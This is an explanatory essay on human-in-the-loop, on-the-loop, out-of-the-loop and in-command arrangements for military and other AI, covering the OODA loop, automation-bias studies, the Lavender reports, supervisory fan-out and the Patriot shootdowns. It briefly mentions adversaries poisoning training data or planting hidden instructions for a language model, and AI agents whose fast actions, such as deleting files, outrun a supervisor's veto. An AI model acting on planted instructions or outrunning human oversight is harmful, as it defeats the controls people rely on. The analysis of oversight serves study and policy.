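# Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, human-out-of-the-loop and human-in-command: which allow meaningful human control

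## The decision loop and the places a person can have in it

Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, human-out-of-the-loop and human-in-command are four labels for the part a person plays in an automated system's decisions, especially when the system uses artificial intelligence. A human-in-the-loop system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. A human-on-the-loop system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can stop or override it. Once someone activates a human-out-of-the-loop system, it selects and carries out actions without human input or supervision. Human-in-command means that a person decides whether, when and how to use the system, but does not necessarily approve or monitor individual actions.

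Most of the literature concerns weapons, where the action may be an attack on people, but the vocabulary is also used in other fields. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, collects examples from legislators, technology companies and the CIA, who all speak of a "human in the loop" when they explain how they supervise AI. The term "loop" comes from both a theory of how people make decisions in combat and the feedback loop of control engineering.

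### Boyd's loop

John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel who had flown the F-86 fighter in Korea, developed the combat theory. He came to think that pilots who could observe, orient, decide and act faster than their opponents gained a decisive edge, as Raska (2025) recounts in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*. These four phases make up the "OODA loop". From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, Boyd expanded the idea in a series of briefings to include whole armies and their commanders.

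Marra and McNeil (2013), in *Understanding “the Loop”*, explain the stages with a man who meets a boulder on the road. He observes the boulder's height and the ground on either side. He orients himself by working out from this that the boulder is too heavy to push and too tall to climb, but that there is room on the left. He weighs a retreat or a risky climb against going around, and decides to go around. Then he acts by walking to the left. A person does all this without stopping. A robot needs machinery for every stage, and it may be good at one and poor at another. It may have excellent cameras but still have to stop while its processor works out what they show. A fault at the observe stage also limits every later stage.

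In *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, Blaha describes a loop in which each later stage also feeds back into observation, so what a person has understood and decided steers what that person looks for next. The decision may be to go back and look again. The results of an action return only as new observations, so they can influence the next decision only after the person has made sense of them.

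This sense-making is orientation, which Boyd (1987), in *Organic Design for Command and Control*, called the *Schwerpunkt* of the loop, a German military term for the focal point of an effort. He described orientation as the images and impressions of the world that come from a person's heredity, culture, earlier experience and present circumstances. It is central because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Two pilots with identical instruments and equal reflexes will fight differently if one has seen the opponent's manoeuvre before. A quick decision based on a false picture of the situation therefore gains nothing, and the best way to beat an enemy is to distort the enemy's picture.

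In the briefing, Boyd complained that the armed forces had responded to failures such as the evacuation of Saigon with more sensors, computers and communications, as if hardware were the solution. He wanted commanders and subordinates to share so much experience that they could act together with little explicit instruction. He also equated the OODA loop with the command and control loop, the process by which commanders direct their forces and keep track of what those forces do.

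Most of this dropped out as the model spread. According to Polk's *A Critique of the Boyd Theory*, most of the US services adopted only the four steps into their doctrine, as a handy description of command and control. The Marine Corps adopted much more of the theory, but it too came to emphasize time. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* (Price, 2023) opens with a Marine general, Charles Krulak, who summed up Boyd's lesson as "compressing time". From the mid-1990s, the doctrine of network-centric warfare, which joined sensors, shared information and precision weapons in one network, aimed to speed up decision cycles. In 2009 the Air Force cited compressing the OODA loop as one of the main reasons to rely more on drones.

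Boyd partly invited this emphasis on speed by referring repeatedly in his 1987 briefing to reducing one's own time and stretching out the adversary's. Speed is probably also the part of the theory for which a defence ministry can buy equipment. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, separates the "simple" loop, the four steps alone, from the "real" loop of Boyd's last briefing, in which orientation and its feedback channels dominate. Critics have objected that even the full version is loose, borrows from thermodynamics and quantum mechanics for effect, and has little use outside air combat. Johnson replies that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders think, not as a tested model.

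The place of people in automated systems depends largely on which reading of the loop one takes. If the loop is a race, the human is the slow component and the obvious one to remove, but if orientation matters most, one has to ask who, if anyone, understands the situation in which the weapon fires.

### The engineers' loop

Engineers used the phrase "human in the loop" before Boyd's OODA loop existed. They meant a feedback loop, in which a system measures its own output, compares it with the intended value, and corrects the difference. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room. A driver who holds a steady speed by glancing at the speedometer and adjusting the pedal is part of a similar loop.

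In *A Review of the Fields of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications*, a report for NASA, Pedelty (1965) divided control systems into those "without a human in the loop" and those with one. This is an early use of the phrase, though not necessarily the first. In Pedelty's account of how automation advances, engineers build a working system with a person in it, establish what the person does to control it, and design machinery that does the same. They can take the person out if the machinery is precise and reliable enough; otherwise the person stays but has less tedious work. Pedelty's example was the autopilot, which kept an aircraft stable and left the pilot free to plan the flight, navigate and avoid storms and other aircraft.

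In the engineers' loop, a signal circulates and the person is a component that keeps some quantity near its proper value. Whether to keep that component depends on performance. Boyd's loop describes how somebody thinks when they have to work out what is going on and may change plans as a result. The engineers' scheme also had only two places, inside and outside the loop. The pilot who let the autopilot fly and watched the sky still counted as in the loop, though a present-day writer would probably say "on the loop".

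Marra and McNeil assert that people who argue over humans in, on or out of the loop are talking about Boyd's loop. Given Pedelty's report, that cannot be quite right historically, but it is a fair description of military usage since about 2010. It is also practical, because we can ask who performs each of Boyd's four stages separately.

### How weapons got their labels

The US Air Force was using the newer preposition by 2009, when it forecast that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, and no longer "in" it. What made the set of three standard was Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a 50-page report that the advocacy group published with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It sorted robotic weapons by how much a human has to do with their actions:

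- in-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only with a human command;
- on-the-loop weapons do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them;
- out-of-the-loop weapons do so without any human input or interaction.

Human Rights Watch wrote that weapons "are often divided" in this way, so it did not claim to have invented the division. Its report argued that robots could not make the judgements that the laws of war require, such as telling a frightened civilian from an attacker, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a killing that a machine had chosen. The division suited this case because, on that view, a weapon becomes more objectionable the less part a human has in its decisions.

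The labels caught on within months. In a follow-up paper, Human Rights Watch (2013) matched them to the terms of a directive that the US Department of Defense had issued in November 2012. The directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" corresponds to on the loop. Its "autonomous weapon system" corresponds to out of the loop, but also includes supervised systems. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) took the title of their law article on autonomous weapons, *Out of the Loop*, from the phrase and cited the 2012 report in their first footnote. More than a decade later, DiNapoli, who wants the Pentagon to give up loop language, still defines the three terms with quotations from that report. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, found that academia, government and industry use the terms inconsistently. The set of terms has also grown, and Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How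 to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, list humans over, along and beyond the loop as well as the familiar positions.

An older scale helps to fix the boundary between "in" and "on" the loop. The engineer Thomas Sheridan ranked automation in ten levels, reproduced by Marra and McNeil, and at the highest the computer decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. An operator who does nothing therefore prevents the action at level 5 but permits it at level 6. *Human-On-the-Loop* (Verney, Vinçotte and le Quement, 2021), an essay for NATO's air power centre, draws the line in much the same place. Its writers are two retired French air force officers and a head of marketing, all at Airbus. In its terms, a commander is in the loop when software informs a choice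 that remains wholly the commander's, and on the loop when the software develops the solution and a crew member may refuse it or pick another.

Sheridan's scale has no level for human-in-command. It ranks who chooses an action while the machine is running, and human-in-command is about something else.

### One drone, four arrangements

Suppose a commander expects enemy armoured vehicles in a stretch of open country and sends a drone to search it. The drone carries cameras, a small missile and software that can recognise vehicles. Observing means filming the ground. Orienting means working out whether a shape under some trees is an armoured vehicle or a tractor, whether it belongs to the enemy, and whether civilians are close by. Deciding means choosing whether to attack, and acting means launching the missile. The table shows who does what.

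| Arrangement | Definition | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | The drone cannot attack until a person approves | Drone films; operator sees the images | Software proposes "armoured vehicle"; operator checks | Operator | Drone, on the operator's command |
| Human-on-the-loop | The drone attacks by itself while a person monitors and can stop it | Drone films; operator watches | Software classifies; operator follows | Software; operator can veto | Drone; operator can abort |
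| Human-out-of-the-loop | After launch the drone selects and attacks with no human input or supervision | Drone | Software | Software | Drone |
| Human-in-command | A person decides whether, when and how to use the drone, not necessarily each attack | Drone, in the area and hours the commander chose | Software, looking for the kind of target the commander chose | Software, within those limits | Drone |

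Even in the top row, software does part of the cycle. It has detected and labelled the shape under the trees before the person looks, so part of orientation, the stage Boyd considered decisive, is already complete. Much present-day military software works this way. Raska describes systems that fuse data and recognise patterns at the orient stage and offer aids at the decide stage, with partial automation where time is short.

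The two bottom rows can describe the same flight, because somebody launched the out-of-the-loop drone too and may have chosen its area with care. The labels in, on and out describe a person's position relative to a cycle that is already running. Human-in-command describes a person outside the cycle, who decides whether to start it and sets its limits. If the drone finds six vehicles, the cycle runs six times. An operator in the loop gives or refuses approval six times, and an operator on the loop has six chances to step in. The commander has made one decision, before anybody knew how many vehicles there would be or what would be next to them.

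Usage varies. The American Security Project, a US think tank that also sorts systems by the OODA loop, describes in-the-loop systems as ones "with a human in command", which is nearly the opposite of the sense in the table.

Meaningful human control is enough control for a person to shape the outcome knowingly and be accountable for it, though writers dispute the exact conditions. It matters because applying the laws of war takes judgement about whom and what a force may attack, because someone must be responsible for a wrongful strike, and because a person with real power to intervene can catch a machine's error before it kills someone.

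According to one argument, meaningful human control is possible when a person is in the loop or on the loop, but not when the person is only in command or the system is fully autonomous. If that is right, the commander who chose the drone's area, hours and targets did not have meaningful control over its attacks, however carefully he chose them.

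## Human-in-the-loop: a person approves each action

A human-in-the-loop system needs a person's approval before it acts, so a lost radio link stops an attack. Küsters and Conradie state the condition slightly more broadly, requiring the human to "approve or select" each outcome before the system acts on it. The condition always applies to a particular action, so a drone may fly and film by itself but need its operator's approval to fire a missile.

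### Three versions of approval

The definition settles who decides. It leaves open who observes and who orients, so it covers some very different jobs.

An operator can do nearly all the work, including watching the drone's video, identifying the vehicle and checking for civilians, while the drone only carries the camera and the missile. Alternatively, software can search the video and list possible targets, such as four vehicles ranked by threat, and the operator picks one or none. Or the software can propose a single target, which the operator accepts or rejects.

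Real arrangements often combine several kinds of human involvement. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) gives recruiters at the company Jobindex as a good example of human-in-the-loop work. They assess the candidates that software recommends, but also read the job advertisement themselves and add people from their own searches. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, identifies three points of human control in CODE, a US project that lets one person direct a group of drones. The operator draws a box on the map for the drones to search, confirms each target they find, and accepts the plan of attack.

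A decision support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions to a person who decides. Armed forces have had such systems since the 1970s, according to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*. The early ones followed decision trees that people wrote by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from data. Such systems do much of the observing and orienting and can also rank courses of action. One example is the Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision to help find targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. Presumably many of those 2,000 were observing and orienting. The few people who remain still give approval, but software has largely put together what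 they are approving.

### What the person sees before deciding

Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that software partly determines a decision in advance by ranking, framing and narrowing the information that reaches the human. Suppose a drone's software detects six vehicles and drops four that score below a threshold, so the operator never learns of them. It lists one of the other two first, so the operator looks at that one first. It labels the vehicle "armoured, 94 per cent" and crops the picture so tightly that a farmhouse thirty metres away is outside the frame. The operator is free to refuse and nothing on the screen is false, but the software cropped out the reason to refuse, the farmhouse, before the decide stage began.

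A reviewer can reject a bad recommendation but cannot approve a good one that the software never made.

Davidovic raises a subtler problem, which arises even when everyone does their job well. Developers test a targeting system together with trained operators, and if the pair make too many mistakes, the developers change whatever is causing them, often the display. Davidovic imagines testers who keep distrusting correct recommendations because an object next to the target looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers remove the misleading object from the screen, and accuracy rises because the testers now accept more of the correct recommendations. But the operators agree because the developers adjusted the display until they did, and Davidovic doubts that such oversight is very meaningful. One could add that if the object really is a school bus, the operator will not see it.

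An enemy can exploit the same dependence by manipulating what the person is asked to approve. Küsters and Conradie point out that an adversary who knows a human approves every target has a reason to corrupt the earlier stages, by feeding false signals to the sensors, poisoning the training data or planting hidden instructions in text that a language model will read.

Human approval can fail even when no machine is involved. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and both the snipers and the machine-gun team reported enemy movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers. He had full authority to refuse, but all the information he received favoured firing. Ramos concludes that software that flagged contradictions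 between the reports might have helped, and that a person should still make the lethal decision. The episode supports the first conclusion better than the second, because a person did make the decision and based it on wrong information.

### Two hard cases

An operator sees a tank, decides to attack it and launches a homing missile. Software then steers the missile, and perhaps nobody can call it back. Under the definition, the human is still in the loop, because the action that needed approval was the attack on that tank. The operator approved it after observing and orienting, and the missile carries out the act stage.

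A weapon is human-in-the-loop only if it attacks the target that the operator chose. Wood and colleagues describe long-range anti-ship missiles that can select specific targets within a group of vessels. If the commander picked the ship and the missile only has to find it, the commander approved the attack. If the commander approved an attack on the group and software picks the ship, nobody approved that choice. Ukrainian firms sell modules that take over the "last mile" of a drone's flight when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. A drone that continues towards a vehicle the pilot had already marked is still acting on an approval, but one that finds a new vehicle after losing the link is not. Israel's HARPY, which circles over an area and attacks any radar it detects there, is clearly outside the definition, because the person who launches it approves a search rather than a particular target.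 Davidovic sees no moral difference between approving one target and approving a description of targets, provided the information is equally good. Even if that is right, only the first is human-in-the-loop.

Software that only recommends targets cannot fire anything, so a human always has to act before anyone dies, and an army can call any such system human-in-the-loop. But the definition requires a person to approve each action. If a commander signs a list of 500 names and officers then pass the coordinates to aircraft, one human decision has produced 500 attacks, and nobody has approved them individually. If an officer instead goes through the names one at a time and can remove any of them, each attack has been approved. The software is the same in both cases, so classifying it requires knowing the procedure around it.

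### Experiments on approval

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. The largest military-themed experiment on both is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

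Participants had to judge from an aircraft's features whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each. Participants gave an answer, received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in training.

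People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak in the middle to overconfidence, because people with a little knowledge think they understand the technology before they have learned its limits. Switching on AI advice also varied with skill at the task, from 18 per cent of the time for participants who got every practice round right to more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

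Switching is a rough measure, because it is sensible to change a wrong answer after good advice. The participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer who sees the recommendation first has no earlier answer to defend, so the experiment may well understate how much recommendations influence officers in practice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. These percentages are low partly because they include trials with good advice. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences such as practice scores gives estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Cadets also paid attention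 to how well tested the adviser was, which the comparison group hardly did.

Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but the arithmetic gives reason to doubt that figure.

Kahn and colleagues describe these as trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But the cadets had 516 such trials, nearly as many as the expected total of easy rounds with AI advice, which is about 524 (236 cadets × five rounds × four of the nine conditions). The 516 therefore probably include people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

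In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to yes-or-no approval. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables. The last seven counted towards the score, and four of those had a wrong suggestion. Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors with a wrong digit, about 77 per cent of those with a number from the wrong year or category, and 31 per cent of those they could notice only by understanding the reporting rules.

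A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference, and neither did three wrong suggestions in a row at the start, which might have put people on their guard. Participants who had said they liked AI in a survey a week earlier let more errors through than the sceptics. The extra effort of typing in the correct figure after rejecting a suggestion led participants to reject fewer, though they also raised fewer false alarms and were no less accurate overall. The task was dull and nobody's life depended on it, but deciding whether a man is a lawful target is much more like answering a question about the reporting rules than spotting a wrong digit.

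Professionals can also fail to screen out discriminatory AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with help from an AI. The staff followed its advice in 55 per cent of cases, and were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Experience may not help either. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* recounts a recruiting study in which more experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped making an effort.

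### The reports from Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in Gaza. Wood and colleagues, who rely on such reporting, describe it as a database that gives people a risk score based on phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address. A companion system, Gospel, deals with buildings and infrastructure. Lavender listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians, according to Democracy Now!, which interviewed the reporter, Yuval Abraham.

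According to the passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the software had chosen someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives the reported error rate as 10 per cent.

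The IDF rejected this account. It denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one, and said its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful (The Washington Times, 2024). It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives the army may attack (quoted in Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, also think the accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds that the evidence points to a concern with speed over accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems.

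A human approves the strikes in both versions. The dispute is over what the approver did beforehand. If the 20-second account is right, the check would have caught a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civilian listed by mistake. If commanders had told officers to accept every name above a certain score, the officers would have been following a policy rather than showing automation bias, and the commanders would have decided how many mistakes to tolerate.

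Küsters and Conradie also discuss a 2026 strike on an Iranian elementary school on the first day of open US hostilities. Iranian media reported 175 deaths. Küsters and Conradie consider it increasingly certain that the AI model Claude, working within Maven, identified the school as a target. They cite a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline suggests that the blame on AI was misplaced. These sources do not establish what part AI played, so the strike is not evidence about human approval.

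### What a reviewer lets through

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong, the error rate reported for Lavender. The table compares four ways of reviewing them and shows how much depends on the reviewer.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones approved | Right ones approved | Errors among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
| Rejects 20% of the wrong and 2% of the right | 80 | 882 | 8.3% |
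| Rejects 20% of both | 80 | 720 | 10.0% |
| Rejects 80% of the wrong and 2% of the right | 20 | 882 | 2.2% |

The reviewer in the second row rejects 38 recommendations and could truthfully tell an inquiry so, yet the error rate has hardly moved. The reviewer in the third row looks far stricter, with 200 rejections, but has not improved the error rate. The improvement depends on how much more often a reviewer rejects wrong recommendations than right ones. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several tests for excessive reliance, including whether people accept more recommendations than the system gets right. The second-row reviewer fails this test, accepting 96 per cent of recommendations from software that is right 90 per cent of the time. The third-row reviewer passes it without reducing the error rate, so an army that monitored only acceptance rates would learn little about whether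 its reviewers were catching errors.

People can also do harm by rejecting good recommendations. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 firms in which managers who overrode a hiring test more often tended to end up with worse employees.

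Adding a second reviewer is an obvious remedy, but the two are unlikely to make their mistakes independently. If they did, and each caught 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations, only 4 in every 100 would get past both. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when all of them have seen the same suggestion.

Calculating these percentages also requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, which is easy in the aircraft task. In hiring, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes, people may disagree about what a fair outcome would have been, which makes it hard to show that the machine unduly influenced the reviewer. After an air strike, the evidence of whether the recommendation was wrong may be buried under rubble.

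### Training, interfaces and time

Defenders of approval reply that these failures come from particular set-ups, and that people can review well with preparation. Some of the evidence supports them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, three studies found much weaker bias and four found none. Thirteen studies are not many, and the study of bankers and recruiters by Gaudeul and colleagues is a large counterexample, but laboratory results probably exaggerate the problem for skilled people doing their own jobs.

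The best evidence for training comes from the West Point cadets, who received instruction in AI and in military decisions and followed wrong advice about half as often as their civilian peers. The instruction may not have caused this difference, because the cadets had also chosen a military career and took the survey three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the link.

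*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested interfaces more directly. It studied people who check whether a court may rule against a defendant who has not responded. Some worked unaided, and others had an assistant that cited the relevant evidence. The aided reviewers were more accurate and 24 to 34 per cent faster. Where filings had major defects, they were nine percentage points better both at rejecting invalid cases and at accepting valid ones. This partly answers Davidovic's worry about displays that merely produce agreement, because the aided reviewers also got better at rejecting invalid cases. A citation, unlike a bare score, gives the reviewer something to check. Explanations alone help less. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an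 explanation of how the algorithm worked. The same article mentions British child welfare workers who did correct an algorithm's bad advice.

A court filing, however, contains most of what its reviewer needs, while a targeting officer may have to ask for another drone pass or a second intelligence source, which takes time however good the display is. Küsters and Conradie propose a minimum review period before anyone can act on a recommendation, and argue that urgency did not rule out proper review in the Gaza cases they discuss. A minimum period would greatly reduce the number of recommendations officers could review. Twenty officers working eight-hour shifts can review 28,800 recommendations a day at 20 seconds each, but only 960 if the minimum is ten minutes. At that rate, a list of 37,000 names would take them more than five weeks.

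## Human-on-the-loop: a person supervises and can stop the system

A human-on-the-loop system acts without waiting for a reviewer, so a list of 37,000 names would not create a queue. Engineers call this supervisory control, meaning that the machine acts unless the supervisor stops it. If the supervisor of an on-the-loop drone falls asleep, the drone attacks everything its software classifies as a target, whereas a drone that needs approval to fire does not fire while its operator is asleep.

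The US Army's Patriot air defence system can run in semi-automatic or automatic mode with the same radar, missiles and crew. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had followed Patriot for more than 35 years, considers supervising the automatic mode a different job from operating the system by hand, and harder to do well.

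When a supervisor doesn't intervene, the reason is also hard to establish afterwards. An approval leaves a record that someone acted, even if carelessly. If nobody pressed the stop button, the supervisor may have checked the target and agreed, may still have been reading, or may have been looking at another screen.

Some sources define the term differently. The European Union's expert group on AI, in its 2019 ethics guidelines, defined human-on-the-loop as the capability for human intervention during a system's design, together with monitoring of its operation. An engineer who changes the software between versions could satisfy the first part of that definition without being able to stop any particular action. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) say a user is on the loop if they control only the planning of the automation and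 in the loop if they can start or stop it, which would put a supervisor with a stop button in the loop.

### What a working veto needs

To stop a wrong action, a supervisor has to notice that something is happening, understand it well enough to judge it, decide to intervene, and send a stop command that arrives in time. These steps roughly match Boyd's four stages, and the person has to complete them all before the machine completes its own cycle.

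Suppose the drone from the earlier example announces each attack 20 seconds before it fires. The supervisor needs 4 seconds to notice the alert, 6 to understand the picture and 3 to decide, and the command takes 1 second to reach the drone. With these invented figures, a veto arrives after 14 seconds, leaving 6 to spare. That margin disappears if the drone announces two attacks at once. If the supervisor turns to the second only after the first veto has reached the drone, the second veto arrives after 28 seconds, 8 seconds too late. It would be in time only if the second alert came at least 8 seconds after the first.

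A button that stops all attacks at once would solve this problem. Pressing it does little harm when a drone is searching open country. When a battery is under missile attack, pressing it could let a real missile through, so the supervisor has a strong reason not to do so without being sure.

A supervisor is less likely to notice a problem when the machine compensates for it. Cowen and Williams give the example of an uncrewed boat that raises its engine power to hold its position against a strong current or with seaweed around its propeller. The boat stays where it should be, so nothing looks wrong until it can no longer compensate and fails suddenly. They want such a system to alert the supervisor while it is compensating.

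A supervisor needs evidence beyond the machine's conclusion to understand the situation. If the screen shows only the word "hostile", the supervisor has nothing to check in those six seconds. Deciding also requires the authority to overrule the system, and some willingness to do so even when it has been right all week.

How late a person can usefully stop a system depends on the action. A Patriot operator can abort a missile after launch. But an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, may have already caused widespread damage by the time someone stops it. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents move fast and can act across many systems at once, so a small mistake can cascade. Stopping an agent does not restore the files it has deleted. A stop command also needs a working communication link. Without one, the system continues unsupervised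 unless its designers have programmed it to stop.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Supervision saves labour if one person can look after several machines. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can control "fan-out", a term that *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) traces through research on robot fleets. A common formula is:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

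Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person spends on it each time it needs help. If a robot can go 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of help, fan-out is 75 / 15 = 5. While the first robot works alone for 60 seconds, the operator can help four others for 15 seconds each.

According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood studied fan-out in a simulated search task and calculated it by dividing the autonomous time by the interaction time, which would give four in this example. The longer formula adds one because the operator is always handling one robot while the others work, as *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) explains for a fleet of robot arms. Olsen and Wood's users gained little from having more than about eight robots, though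 the limit depends heavily on the task.

The formula overstates what a supervisor can do because it assumes that the machines need help one after another. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from measurements of a single robot that ten robots would occupy a shared operator for 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The paper notes that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

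Suppose the five robots' times vary at random around the same averages of 60 and 15 seconds. In a standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times, at least one robot is waiting for the operator about 55 per cent of the time, and the average wait is about 19 seconds. A supervisor with a 20-second window would on average have one second left to do 14 seconds of work. Waits would probably be longer in a war, because one raid or burst of jamming can set off alarms on several machines at once.

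In most of this research, a robot that gets no help stops and loses time. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes large teams whose requests overwhelm the operator, so robots have to wait, and proposes that each robot decide whether to interrupt the operator at all. A weapon under supervisory control, however, fires even when its supervisor is busy.

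### Losing track of a system that works

People who supervise automation are often slow to take over when it fails. This out-of-the-loop performance problem can affect someone whose official position is on the loop. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. When the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness, or knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. How much control people kept while working with the automation strongly influenced how much awareness they lost.

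Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had moved from actively processing information to passively receiving it. If they are right, telling supervisors to pay closer attention is not enough, because a person can follow every step as a program chooses a route without asking where each road leads, as they would have to if they were planning it themselves. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) therefore explored intermediate levels of automation, which leave part of the task to the person, to keep people involved.

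Boredom adds to the problem. After the Patriot accidents of 2003, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to establish vigilance after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody should expect people to watch intently for hours while nothing unusual happens. Reliability makes the job harder, because each correct decision gives the supervisor more reason to stop checking. When a system rarely fails, its supervisor also gets little practice at dealing with failures.

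For the same reason, Hawley argues that automation does not reduce the need for training. Supervisors have to know how the system reaches its conclusions to see when it is wrong, and they have to take over in unusual cases the software cannot handle. Simulators can help, but it is difficult to rehearse an extreme situation that nobody has foreseen.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units engaged 11 targets in that campaign, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two were these aircraft.

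The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at night. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's designers had based those criteria on missiles from around the world rather than on Iraq's. The aircraft did not reply to the battery's identification signal, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not see. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. If they had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

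A minute is more than four times the 14 seconds in the example above, so lack of time alone does not explain the mistake. The crew lacked independent information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. They also had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

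It is doubtful that this was a failed veto. The ministry writes that the crew launched the missile, which sounds more like an approval. Hawley's account suggests that Patriot was in automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, calls the operating protocol "largely automatic".

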